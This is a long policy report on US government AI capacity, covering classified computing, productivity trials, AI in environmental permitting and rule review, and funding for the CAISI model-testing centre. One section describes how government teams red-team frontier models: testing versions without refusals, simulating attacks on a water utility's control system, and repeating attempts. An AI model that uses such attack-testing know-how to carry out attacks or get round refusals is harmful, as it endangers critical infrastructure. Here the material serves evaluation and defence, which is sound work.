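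Agencies are also short of computers that can run AI on classified data. In 2025, Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer said that, as far as he knew, this was more than anyone else in the Defense Department had on classified networks. Commercial data centres were using tens or hundreds of thousands of the same chips.

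AFPI proposes that the Energy and Defense Departments build or convert data centres with the capacity of at least 100,000 H100s, perhaps within 18 months. That is about 3,600 times what Central Command bought. The comparison illustrates the shortage but doesn't establish how much capacity the government needs, because Central Command is a single customer and the new centres would serve the whole national security establishment. Running a finished model for a few thousand analysts also takes far fewer chips than training a new one. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, excluding buildings and power. A sensible approach would be to measure how long classified jobs now wait for a computer, then build in stages.

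AFPI proposes sharing the cost with commercial data centre companies, possibly in return for part of the revenue. It cites as a precedent an Energy Department project with Nvidia and Oracle, planned on the same scale. Sharing would save public money at the start, but it could also make it hard for the military to switch to other companies later.

### Minutes that staff say they save

Most evidence on whether AI helps officials is self-reported. The largest trial gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 British civil servants for three months in late 2024. They used it to draft documents, summarise meetings and prepare reports. The government announced that it could save each of them nearly two weeks a year, and Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report* gives the same figure. According to Computer Weekly, more than a third of users said they saved over half an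 hour a day.

If the two-week estimate is right, those 20,000 people gain 40,000 working weeks a year, about as much as 870 extra full-time staff. A gain that large should eventually show up as shorter queues, lower overtime or more finished work. The Department for Business and Trade looked for such effects in a separate evaluation of about 1,000 Copilot licences, also in late 2024. Its staff liked the tool and reported saving time, but the evaluators found no evidence that the savings had made the department more productive.

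Participants in other trials reported even larger time savings. Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT to about 175 state employees, who estimated that it saved them an average of 95 minutes a day, counting only the days they used it. A British trial of AI coding tools reported a saving of 56 minutes a day, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. The trial's own report recommended better ways to measure the time saved.

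People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken by another method. They may remember that a draft appeared in seconds and forget the ten minutes they spent correcting it. They may also create work for colleagues, who have to read a longer memo. The choice of participants can exaggerate the gain further. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency distributed more than 5,765 Copilot licences between January and June 2024, but agencies nominated the staff who received them. A manager is likely to nominate people who are keen to try the tool, and keen users probably get more out of it than others would.

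*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that productivity gains from AI often stay with the individual worker. The paper draws on a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Among users, 79 percent said AI had made them more productive, but only 29 percent said it had raised what their employers expected of them. If four-fifths of an office worked much faster, its managers would presumably notice and ask for more. The gains may be small, or staff may use the time they save for breaks, better work or tasks that nobody counts.

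In the American part of the survey, 74 percent of respondents had used AI at work, but only 32 percent said that their organisation had adopted it. This fits Ball's description of staff using personal accounts, but it is weak evidence about federal agencies because the respondents came from an online panel, about two-fifths of the Americans worked in education, and only 19 percent, or about 180 people, worked for the federal government.

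### Trials that measured the work

A few experiments have checked what people produced. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) compared staff at the Central Bank of Ireland who used generative AI with a control group on two kinds of task. On tasks that required understanding documents, staff with AI scored 17 percent higher on quality, and their average completion time improved by 34 percent. On a data task, they scored 12 percent lower and were no faster. Without a control group, the bank might have concluded that AI helped with both.

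The Department for Business and Trade saw a similar difference when it observed people at work. Copilot helped them summarise reports, but those who used it to analyse data in Excel were slower and less accurate. An agency that bought the tool for all its staff because it helped with summaries could make its analysts worse at their jobs.

The most useful recent trial is reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which tested caseworkers at nonprofit organisations who help the public claim benefits. The caseworkers answered questions about food aid, which has complicated eligibility rules. Those without a chatbot answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. Those who saw suggestions from a highly accurate chatbot scored 27 percentage points higher, or about 76 percent.

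That very large improvement eliminated about half of the wrong answers. But even with a highly accurate chatbot, the caseworkers still got roughly one question in four wrong, so they must have rejected or overlooked some correct suggestions. A caseworker who trusts a chatbot too much will also repeat its errors. An agency therefore has to test its staff and the software together, because the chatbot's accuracy alone would have given a much too optimistic forecast.

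Nava, which developed an assistive chatbot for caseworkers, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 125 participants and hypothetical questions based on real cases. It also ran a 14-week pilot with people doing their ordinary work. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a summary of the evaluation, reports an average accuracy improvement of 40 percent. If that is relative to the 49 percent baseline, it comes to about 20 percentage points, which is plausible for an average that includes less accurate chatbots. During the pilot in Los Angeles, however, caseworkers tended to use the tool less over time, which could limit its benefit even if it performs well in tests.

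The two experiments had conflicting results on where AI helps most. In Ireland, it helped most on simpler questions and made performance worse on complex ones. The caseworkers using Nava's chatbot gained most on the hardest cases. This may be because the questions were hard for different reasons. Nava's chatbot looked up program rules in approved sources and cited them, so it could easily find a rule that few people remember. A data problem with several steps gives a model more chances to go wrong, and a user may not spot the mistake.

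Some of this evidence is also dated. The Australian and British Copilot trials took place in 2024, and the Irish results appeared in February 2025, so the models they tested were about two years old or older by December 2026. Models have improved greatly since then, and the poor results on data work may no longer hold. The caseworker study is more recent, and its main lesson is about how people respond to advice, which a better model will not automatically fix. None of these experiments tested a current agent that can work through a whole case by itself.

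### What to record before and after

Governments rarely collect the figures that would settle these questions. OECD's *Generative AI experimentation in government* found that few governments systematically measure performance, impact or compliance. In the United States, M-25-21 already requires agencies to compare the expected benefits of a high-impact AI use with their existing process as part of an impact assessment. An agency can do that properly only if it measured the process before adopting the AI.

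That baseline should include human mistakes. Stanford RegLab told OMB that people deciding eligibility for food aid made errors 44 percent of the time. Software that is wrong in 15 percent of cases might greatly improve on that, although its mistakes could fall on different people. The same software would do a lot of harm in an office where staff are wrong 5 percent of the time.

Saved time can hide a loss of quality. Suppose the disability agency decides 1,000 claims a month and spends four hours on each. AI cuts this to three and a half hours, saving 500 hours a month. But the share of wrong decisions rises from 10 to 13 percent, which adds 30 mistakes. If each takes 20 hours to correct on appeal, the agency spends an extra 600 hours, 100 more than it saved. If the claimants don't appeal, the agency still records a 500-hour saving, but 30 more people a month are left with the wrong decision.

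To find out whether AI caused a change, the agency could introduce it in a randomly chosen half of its offices and in the rest six months later. Without this comparison, it might mistake the effect of a fall in claims for an effect of the software. It could also borrow the design of an Australian experiment, *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, in which each participant does two randomly chosen tasks with AI and two without, and outside public servants grade the answers. This controls for differences between people, but the tasks are fictional and last 30 minutes at most, so the agency would still need to follow real cases.

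For the disability agency, the useful figures before and after adoption would be:

- the number of claims decided each month, and how long claimants wait;
- staff hours per claim, including time spent checking the AI and correcting its work;
- the share of wrong decisions in a random sample, judged by experienced officials who don't know which claims involved AI;
- how those mistakes divide between easy and hard claims, and between groups of claimants;
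- the number of appeals, and how many succeed;
- the full cost per claim, including licences, training and security.

The agency should also record how many staff still use the tool three and six months after adoption, how often they reject its advice, and how often they were right to do so. It should note the model's version each time and repeat the accuracy test whenever the supplier changes the model.

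## Speeding up permits and rule review

An agency with good engineers and the right software can still take four years to approve a power line. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, so slow decisions about power plants and transmission lines can hold back AI however good the models are. Permitting is also a direct test of state capacity, because it shows whether a government can decide while the decision is still useful. Jennifer Pahlka, who comes to the subject from the left, praised Republican thinking on permitting when Statecraft's host asked her to name something good the other side was doing.

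### How an environmental review works

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an agency must study the environmental effects of a major decision but does not have to choose the least harmful option. A project usually needs a review because it crosses federal or tribal land or receives federal money. A data centre on private land may therefore not need a review, even if the transmission line that supplies it does.

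Most reviews are short. In *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka and Landau (2026) examined about 32,000 reviews of energy projects and found that 91 percent were "categorical exclusions", for types of action that normally do little environmental harm. These take days or weeks. Environmental assessments, the middle level of review, have a legal limit of one year. Full environmental impact statements have a limit of two years, or three for extraordinarily complex projects. They make up only about 1 percent of all NEPA reviews, but they cover many of the largest projects.

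Suppose a company wants to build a long transmission line across federal land. A full review would go through five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The lead agency publishes a notice of intent and settles which effects and alternative routes to study.
2. **Draft.** Agency staff or contractors describe the land as it is now and predict what each route would do to it.
3. **Comments.** The public, tribes and other agencies respond, and the Environmental Protection Agency reviews the draft.
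4. **Final statement and decision.** The lead agency answers the comments, revises its analysis and publishes a final statement. It then signs a record of decision, traditionally at least 30 days later.
5. **Lawsuit.** Opponents may ask a court to find the review inadequate.

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* cites a government study from Trump's first term that found a median length of 397 pages for draft environmental impact statements and 447 for final ones.

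The White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which oversees NEPA, published the latest official figures on review times in January 2025. Its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports that the median time from notice of intent to final statement was 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. About 41 percent met the two-year limit. A few very slow cases pull up the average: between 2021 and 2024, reviews took a mean of 3.8 years to reach a decision but a median of 2.5. Advocates of reform tend to quote the mean, while defenders of NEPA tend to quote the median. The median better describes a typical project, but investors also have to consider the risk of a much longer review.

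These figures include time when nobody was working on the review, perhaps because the applicant had changed the project or run out of money. The Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes much of the current reform, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. CEQ's data are not complete enough to test that claim, because agencies have not consistently recorded when or why a review stopped.

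Lawsuits can add years to the process. Carlton Fields' *NEPA* reports roughly 100 to 150 new cases a year, and the House Natural Resources Committee (2025) says that litigation over an impact statement averages 4.2 years. Agencies may also write longer documents to protect themselves from suits that are never filed, and case counts would not reflect that extra work.

### What AI can do at each stage

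In May 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) issued a Permitting Technology Action Plan on Trump's instructions. Much of what it tries to fix predates AI. Agencies often review the same project on separate, outdated systems, and one government employee told Nextgov/FCW that "tons of stuff" still happened by emailing PDFs and Word documents around (Government Executive, 2025). The plan sets ten minimum requirements for agencies' software, beginning with common data standards. Construction Dive lists others, including automated project screening, comment analysis and case management. The main permitting agencies had to start adopting them by August 28, 2025, according to CEQ's *Implementation Roadmap and Timeline* (2025). The *ePermit Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill in Congress, would require CEQ to design and test prototype tools that agencies could use.

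Screening may save the most time overall, because agencies make so many small decisions. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *First Look at CEQ's Permitting Technology Action Plan* estimates that agencies take about 1.5 million permitting actions in each presidential term. Software that spots a suitable categorical exclusion could spare a small project a year-long assessment. Screening would do little for our transmission line, which is too big to qualify for an exclusion.

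For larger reviews, the Energy Department funds PermitAI, a project at its Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The team first collected more than 120,000 NEPA documents from 60,000 reviews into one searchable dataset. During scoping, an official could use it to find earlier studies of the same valley or bird species. Zapatka and Landau, researchers outside government, drew their figures from the dataset.

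The laboratory's early tests showed that finding the relevant passages first improved models' answers. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (Meyur, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models on 1,590 questions about nine impact statements. Without a document, the models scored 63 to 67 percent. Three of the five did worse when they received the whole document, partly because some could not process all of it. When a search tool first picked out the relevant passages, all five scored between 73 and 75 percent. Those models are now several generations old, so the scores are of historical interest.

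Drafting is harder, because the writer has to combine many sources without getting facts wrong. In *DraftNEPABench*, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues gave AI agents 102 tasks based on real impact statements. For each task, an agent received instructions and reference documents and wrote a section, typically about 1,300 words long. The three AI models that powered the agents then graded all the drafts, including their own, from 1 to 5, where 3 meant partially correct and 4 mostly correct.

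| Agent | Accuracy | Clarity | Overall | Average minutes per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.75 | 12 |
| Codex CLI | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.27 | 8 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.90 | 14 |

All three agents wrote more clearly than accurately, which makes a reviewer's job harder because a wrong number is easy to miss in a fluent paragraph. Human experts gave somewhat higher scores than the AI graders did, averaging 4.1 for Claude Code on a sample of 25 tasks, but they saw only the draft that the AI graders had rated highest for each task. The benchmark did not measure whether a draft would survive in court. The agents ran on models from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

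OpenAI (2026), which helped build the benchmark, announced that experts estimate such agents could save them one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15 percent of drafting time. The estimate is not based on measurements from a live review, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in it. If five hours is 15 percent of the work, a subsection takes about 33 hours, and the expert would still have to do about 28 hours of work. OpenAI nevertheless expects average approval times to eventually fall from months to weeks.

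PermitAI also includes CommentNEPA, a tool that organises and summarises public comments. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally et al., 2025) describes how it works. Ordinary code controls the process and calls a language model for narrow tasks, such as listing the concerns in a letter with supporting quotations. The system records every prompt and output, so an official can trace a summary back to the original words, and experts' corrections improve later results. The team chose this design over an autonomous agent because a tool that misrepresents or ignores objections could lead to lawsuits and a loss of public trust. The need for such tools is growing because members of the public now use AI to write comments too.

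### How much time would that save?

Suppose the transmission line's review takes four years and drafting accounts for a quarter of that, or 12 months. If AI halves the drafting time, the company gets its decision six months sooner, which is worth having, but it still waits three and a half years. If AI saves only OpenAI's 15 percent, the gain is less than two months. Even if AI wrote the whole statement overnight, three years of scoping, field studies, consultation, comments and waiting for signatures would remain.

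A more typical review would save less time but might benefit more. At the 2024 median of 26 months, drafting would take six and a half months on the same assumption. Halving the drafting time would cut the total to about 23 months, just inside the legal limit.

Managers can sometimes save as much time as software. E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* reports that under Biden, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) took 178 days to approve a gas pipeline after its staff had finished the environmental documents. By late 2025, under Trump, it took 102 days. FERC saved those two and a half months at a stage with no environmental drafting left to do.

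Zapatka and Landau recommend hiring and keeping more permitting experts, especially at the Interior, Defense and Energy Departments, which handle many reviews together. They also found that agencies could work faster by studying a whole region or technology once and then writing shorter reviews of individual projects. Only about 12 percent of the longer reviews of low-carbon energy projects used this approach. An AI tool might help agencies reuse the earlier study, but officials would still have to commission it.

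If opponents sue and the case takes the average 4.2 years, the line will take more than eight years in total, and the six months AI saved will be about 6 percent of that. This is why conservatives who want faster permits have focused on the law.

### Changing the law

Several changes came before the latest one. In 2023, Congress set the time limits for reviews, along with page limits. Since then, 35 percent of impact statements for energy projects have exceeded even the higher limit of 300 pages. In May 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County* that judges should defer to agencies on how much detail a review needs. It called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in National Law Review's *Recent Years Have Seen Major Shifts to the NEPA Landscape* (2026). CEQ finished repealing its own NEPA regulations in January 2026, leaving each agency to write its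 own procedures. EIN Presswire's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms*, which presents the administration's own claims, counts 195 categorical exclusions adopted since Trump returned to office.

The Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond's think tank, has worked on permitting as well as AI. Thomas Hochman, who leads its energy and infrastructure team, built a public dashboard showing how long environmental impact statements take by agency, project type and state. According to Hochman's *NEPA EIS Dashboard*, his work has contributed to permitting legislation, executive orders and agency guidance, and he has testified to Congress on NEPA. The dashboard adds modestly to state capacity by letting anyone see which agencies are slow.

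The largest change is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), sponsored by two Republican and two Democratic senators. The Senate voted 73-25 to advance it on November 9, 2026, and passed it 62-33 ten days later. The House approved the Senate's text 249-176 on December 1, and Trump signed it on December 3, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026).

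For our transmission line, the main changes would come after the review. The Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026) says that opponents get 150 days to bring certain challenges, and that generally only people who raised the issue in detail during the comment period can sue. If a court finds the review inadequate, it will usually send the matter back to the agency without cancelling the permit or stopping construction. Agencies must also make their remaining decisions on a project within three or four months of finishing the review. Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* adds that FERC gets more power to approve interstate lines when a state's process has stalled.

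The act also makes permits harder to revoke, which helped bring the parties together. The administration suspended five offshore wind projects in December 2025, and Democratic negotiators said this destroyed the trust they needed for a deal (Associated Press' *White House completes plan to curb bedrock environmental law* (2026)). The new protection could stop Trump from blocking wind farms and a future Democratic president from cancelling pipelines. House Speaker Mike Johnson made the conservative case for the act in Townhall's *'Huge Legacy Piece for Trump'* (2026), praising it for setting firm deadlines and stopping activists from "weaponizing the courts to kill projects."

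Eleven House Republicans voted no. Lott (2026), in *Trump Gets His Permitting Overhaul As 46 Democrats Cross Over*, attributes most of their opposition to concern for property rights, since a company with a federal permit may be able to take land from owners who don't want to sell. Their worry exposes a tension in the conservative case, because giving the state more power to build quickly can weaken protections for property owners. On the Statecraft panel, Hammond admired an Ontario tribunal that can override local land-use decisions, and called himself a "Robert Moses libertarian", after the official who rebuilt much of New York and displaced many of its residents.

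### Objections from environmental groups, tribes and voters

Environmental groups split over the act. Hindustan Times' *US Senate passes bill to speed up, energy infrastructure projects* (2026) quotes Evergreen Action, which expected the act to help build clean energy faster, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which expected more pollution and less transparency. The Environmental Integrity Project objected that the act would also speed up gas plants for data centres.

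The act lets agencies revoke permits for fraud, violations of law, and immediate threats to health, safety or the environment. Jim Ramey of the Wilderness Society therefore goes too far when he says, in Aspen Public Radio's *CO senators split on energy permitting bill amid pushback* (2026), that permits would become almost impossible to undo, "even if they're issued illegally." But he has a point about the courts. If a judge agrees that an agency overlooked a threatened species but leaves the permit in force, the company may clear the land before the agency finishes its new review.

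Tribal governments object mainly to changes in historic preservation law. Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026) explains that agencies can now draw the boundaries of a review and make initial findings before they involve tribes. That could be too late for a tribe that knows of a burial site just outside the boundary. Senators had negotiated further changes to address tribal concerns and the taking of land for power lines, but objections from Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, two Democratic opponents of the bill, stopped a planned vote on them. The negotiators still hope to attach the changes to another bill before the end of the year.

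Many voters don't want the data centres. In the November elections, they passed about 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. BAAJA addresses one complaint by directing FERC to make large data centres pay for the grid capacity they need, but it does not cover their water use or air pollution. Merkley and Wyden also tried unsuccessfully to ban data centres on public land.

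Quicker federal reviews won't help a developer whose county has voted against the building. They could increase opposition if residents conclude that Washington has taken away their chance to object. Conservatives who favour local control should find these votes hard to dismiss. Companies may do better to offer towns lower bills and quieter cooling systems than to rely on a faster NEPA review.

### Using AI to prune rules

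Permits are slow partly because so many rules apply to them, and conservatives also hope to use AI to find rules the government no longer needs. The Mercatus Center's RegData project began by using software to count words and phrases in federal regulations that usually create an obligation, such as "shall", "must" and "may not". It finds more than a million. Researchers can use the count to compare agencies and years, but not to measure what a rule costs or achieves, because a requirement to keep a reactor cool counts the same as a requirement to send a form in triplicate.

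Targets based on the number of rules have the same weakness. In January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. Hammond has gone further with "one-in, twenty-out." A ratio forces officials to look for obsolete rules, which they otherwise have little reason to do. But it also rewards them for repealing twenty trivial rules even if they keep the one that causes the most trouble.

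Pahlka's experience suggests that the worst requirements may not be in the regulations. She told the Statecraft audience about new software for GPS satellites that was badly delayed, in part because the Air Force had added a large, unnecessary component to a simple system. The satellites launched with the old software. Everyone believed that Congress required the component, but a friend of Pahlka's found that the law only told agencies to plan their technology. Later guidance had suggested the component as one option, and the suggestion became a requirement as it passed from the federal government to the Pentagon, the Air Force and finally the contract. Pahlka calls this a "cascade of rigidity", and it may also help explain her example of fax requirements that kept returning.

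The satellite mistake was in guidance and a contract, so repealing a regulation would not have fixed it. A language model that can read all these documents could trace each requirement back to its source and flag every place where "may" had become "must," as Pahlka's friend did by hand. That seems a better use of AI than counting restrictions.

The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE had built an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and hoped to eliminate half of them, arguing that no statute required them. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks. A department employee said it had made several errors, including flagging regulatory text as a misreading of the law when the text was correct.

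Checking the tool's work properly would take a manageable amount of staff time. At an hour per rule, about 50 lawyers could check 100,000 rules in a year. At the same rate, about 14 lawyers could have checked the housing department's 1,083 sections in the two weeks. But officials who have promised quick results may skip the check.

Agencies have also begun to draft rules with AI. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write drafts, and that its general counsel wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than perfect. A rough draft does no harm if experts correct it, but this department writes safety rules for aircraft and pipelines, and the benchmark for impact statements suggests that AI drafts seem better than they are.

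Under well-established law, courts can overturn careless repeals. An agency normally has to announce a proposed repeal, invite comments and answer the important ones, just as it does for a new rule. In 1983, in the *State Farm* case, the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a car safety rule because the agency had not given adequate reasons. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to skip the comment process when repealing rules they considered unlawful, relying on a "good cause" exception that judges have generally read narrowly.

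These principles apply whether a person or a program wrote the repeal. A judge will look at the reasons the agency gave, and an agency that can offer only a model's output will probably lose. Misreading a statute is especially risky, because since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges defer to agencies much more on the details of an environmental review. A court might therefore uphold a decision despite an AI error about a bird's nesting season, but it could restore a repealed rule if the AI misread what Congress required, and the agency would have to start again.

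## Building a government team that can test frontier models

Few people in government can test whether a frontier model could help somebody attack a power grid. This is much harder than judging a benefits office's chatbot, which the office can do by comparing its own work before and after adopting it. According to the Institute for Progress, developers keep much of their knowledge secret from competitors, and what is public circulates mainly among outside experts. The institute has estimated what a proper government testing centre would cost. Conservatives who oppose AI regulation have their own reason to want such a centre, because officials who can't measure a danger may ignore it until something goes wrong, and then ban far more than they need to.

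### How a team tests a model

Suppose a company is about to release a new model, and officials want to know whether it could help a small criminal group shut down a city's water supply. The testers first need access to the model. No federal law requires the company to provide it, so CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers, including OpenAI and xAI. Testers also learn more from a version that doesn't refuse such requests, because a model that refuses to discuss hacking may look harmless until somebody finds a way around the refusals.

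The team then needs a realistic test. It might copy a water utility's control system onto isolated computers and record how far the model gets in attacking it. For chemical or nuclear weapons, it would need help from the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security, which have the relevant experts. The Institute for Progress expects a good set of tests to last many years before needing a major update. That seems optimistic, because new models keep doing well on tests that looked hard a year earlier.

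A model's score also depends on its "scaffolding", the software that gives it tools and lets it work through a long task. A poor setup will lead testers to underestimate the model, so they have to try several. They also have to repeat each test many times, because an attacker with enough computing power can keep trying until a rare attempt succeeds. If the model breaks into the copied control system once in every 100 attempts, a team that tries ten times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no break-in. It would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

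Evaluators then have to work out what the results mean. According to the Institute for Progress, they read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gives a simpler example in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press report on CAISI. An AI agent may book the right flight but make a huge mistake in the process that a tester who looks only at the booking will miss.

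Finally, the team has to warn someone who can act. For the water supply, that would include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical infrastructure and would need to know which flaws to fix first. The Institute for Progress says that briefings for policymakers are infrequent and usually too general to answer such questions, because the government has too few experts to prepare them.

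### Fifteen tasks and four roles

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its present purpose in June 2025, when he dropped "safety" from its name. He told it to lead voluntary testing for national security risks, look for weaknesses such as hidden backdoors, and compare American models with those of rivals. He also asked it to resist unnecessary foreign regulation of American companies. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) objected that the old institute's mission had included work with academics and civil society, while CAISI was mainly a contact point for industry. She acknowledged that federal AI standards work had often addressed bias and discrimination inadequately under Biden too.

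A month later, the AI Action Plan recommended 15 more tasks for CAISI, according to a list by the America First Policy Institute. They range from testing Chinese models for Communist Party bias to helping organise a hackathon. CAISI has 20 to 30 full-time employees, or at most two for each of these tasks.

AFPI thinks CAISI needs a clearer mission, and proposes four roles:

- As a technical strike team, it would lend its experts to other agencies, test frontier models, and help developers guard against spies on their own staff.
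- As a bridge between industry and government, it would be the "front door" for companies that want help. One example is "distillation", in which a Chinese company trains its own model on an American model's answers to copy its abilities. Intelligence agencies can disrupt this but have little regular contact with the victims.
- As a frontier analysis unit, it would collect confidential forecasts from companies and send senior officials a quarterly report on international competition, with a classified annex.
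- As a technical standards organisation, it would write guidance on testing and security, and promote American standards abroad.

AFPI illustrates these roles with a dozen activities, so the mission it describes is clearer but hardly smaller. The first two roles also conflict. A company might ask CAISI for help with deregulation just as CAISI finds its new model dangerous, and staff who spend their time helping the company may be reluctant to say so. But developers share their models voluntarily, and they have more reason to share them with an office that is useful to them. CAISI could reduce the conflict by having different staff test models and help companies.

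AFPI also wants Congress to bar CAISI from diversity-related work, though it acknowledges that CAISI has never done any. A broadly worded ban could hinder ordinary measurement. For example, an agency buying fraud-detection software needs to know whether it wrongly accuses some groups of claimants more often than others.

### What the centre would cost

The Institute for Progress sorted CAISI's tasks into four groups and estimated how many people each would need. It assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover other running costs. Each person therefore costs about $350,000 a year. A fully equipped centre would cost $84 million:

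| Part of the budget | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing frontier AI expertise into government | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | 10.2 |
| **Four groups together** | **52.0** |
| Leadership and support staff | 12.7 |
| Overhead (10% of all staff costs) | 6.5 |
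| Contracts and grants (10% of staff and overhead) | 7.1 |
| Computing (8% of staff and overhead) | 5.7 |
| **Total** | **84.0** |

The figure for support staff is what remains of the $84 million total after subtracting the other numbers. It implies about one support worker for every four specialists. The Institute for Progress gives a range of one for every ten to one for every six, which would lower the total to between $74 million and $79 million. Its $84 million is therefore best read as an upper estimate, and the institute writes "up to $84M."

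By the same arithmetic, $84 million would pay for about 185 people. The institute's cheaper option, a "limited" centre costing $26 million, would have about 57. It could run basic tests for the most serious risks and set baseline standards, but would have little time for industry or foreign partners. CAISI's present $15 million would pay for about 33 people, which is close to its actual size, so the model's staff costs seem realistic.

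The computing budget is easier to doubt because the cost model calculates it as a share of staff costs, while the need for computing depends on how many tests the team runs and how long each takes. A cyberattack test that takes an AI agent days, repeated 300 times for each new AI model, could quickly use up $5.7 million. The institute also admits that a flat salary understates the cost of senior researchers, some of whom would need more than the normal federal maximum.

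Published figures for CAISI's current budget differ because they count different things. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, the amount Congress appropriated for fiscal year 2026. The Institute for Progress puts it at $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is spread over two years. AFPI's figure of $30 million is the total CAISI has received since its founding. AFPI also writes that CAISI has no regular annual appropriation, which seems to conflict with the 2026 funding. AFPI cites a 2024 Senate document and may have missed the later decision.

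AFPI reports that Britain has committed more than $330 million to its AI Security Institute, but that total covers several years. The Associated Press says CAISI gets about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. That implies the British institute gets about $80 million a year, close to the cost of an equipped CAISI. AFPI requests $50 million to $100 million a year, a range that includes that figure.

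The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. That looks too high, because American federal spending is roughly four times British public spending, so Britain's $80 million would correspond to over $300 million. Even the lower figure is at least 20 times CAISI's budget.

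Congress could appropriate more. The president requested $27 million in the 2027 budget, about enough for the limited centre. NIST's leaders could also move money from its main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion, roughly 70 percent of it flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 percent of the flexible money, leaving less for other laboratories. Congress could also create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, as the EPIC Act proposes. Their donations might pay for fellowships, but would be a poor way to fund tests of the donors' own models.

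Others on the right besides AFPI support more money for CAISI. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) argued that CAISI had the right focus but too little capacity. It appeared in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank.

### An early test of readiness

In spring 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, both much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks without human help. The Institute for Progress reports that the federal government was largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Only some agencies could use Mythos, and CISA still had no access weeks after the release.

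The institute uses this episode to argue for a bigger CAISI, but more testers would not have solved the whole problem. CISA also needed access to the model, arranged in advance, and staff who knew how to use it to find flaws in government networks before attackers did.

Congress has since considered helping CISA too. In November, Senate appropriators proposed giving it about $2.68 billion for 2027, MeriTalk reports. That is an increase of $77 million, nearly as much as the entire budget of an equipped CAISI. More than $60 million would fund hiring for critical positions, and at least $5 million would pay for AI-assisted tests of civilian agencies' defences. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a proposed pilot that would bring AI specialists into CISA from universities, national laboratories and companies.

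### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump responded with an executive order on advanced AI and security. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects military networks, uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models."

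Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners," such as banks or utilities that need time to fix their systems. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on September 1 and to everyone on October 1, officials could start testing on August 2, two months before the public release. That is long enough to run existing tests many times, but probably too short to invent a new kind of test and check that it works.

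The White House text bars using this part of the order to require a licence or permit for releasing AI models. A bill from Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would make the reviews compulsory. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in form but notes how much permanent structure it creates. Companies may also find it awkward to decline a review, because the government is a large customer and the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over contract terms.

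The order addressed CISA's lack of access. It gave CISA 30 days to help agencies, states, and organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate work on finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

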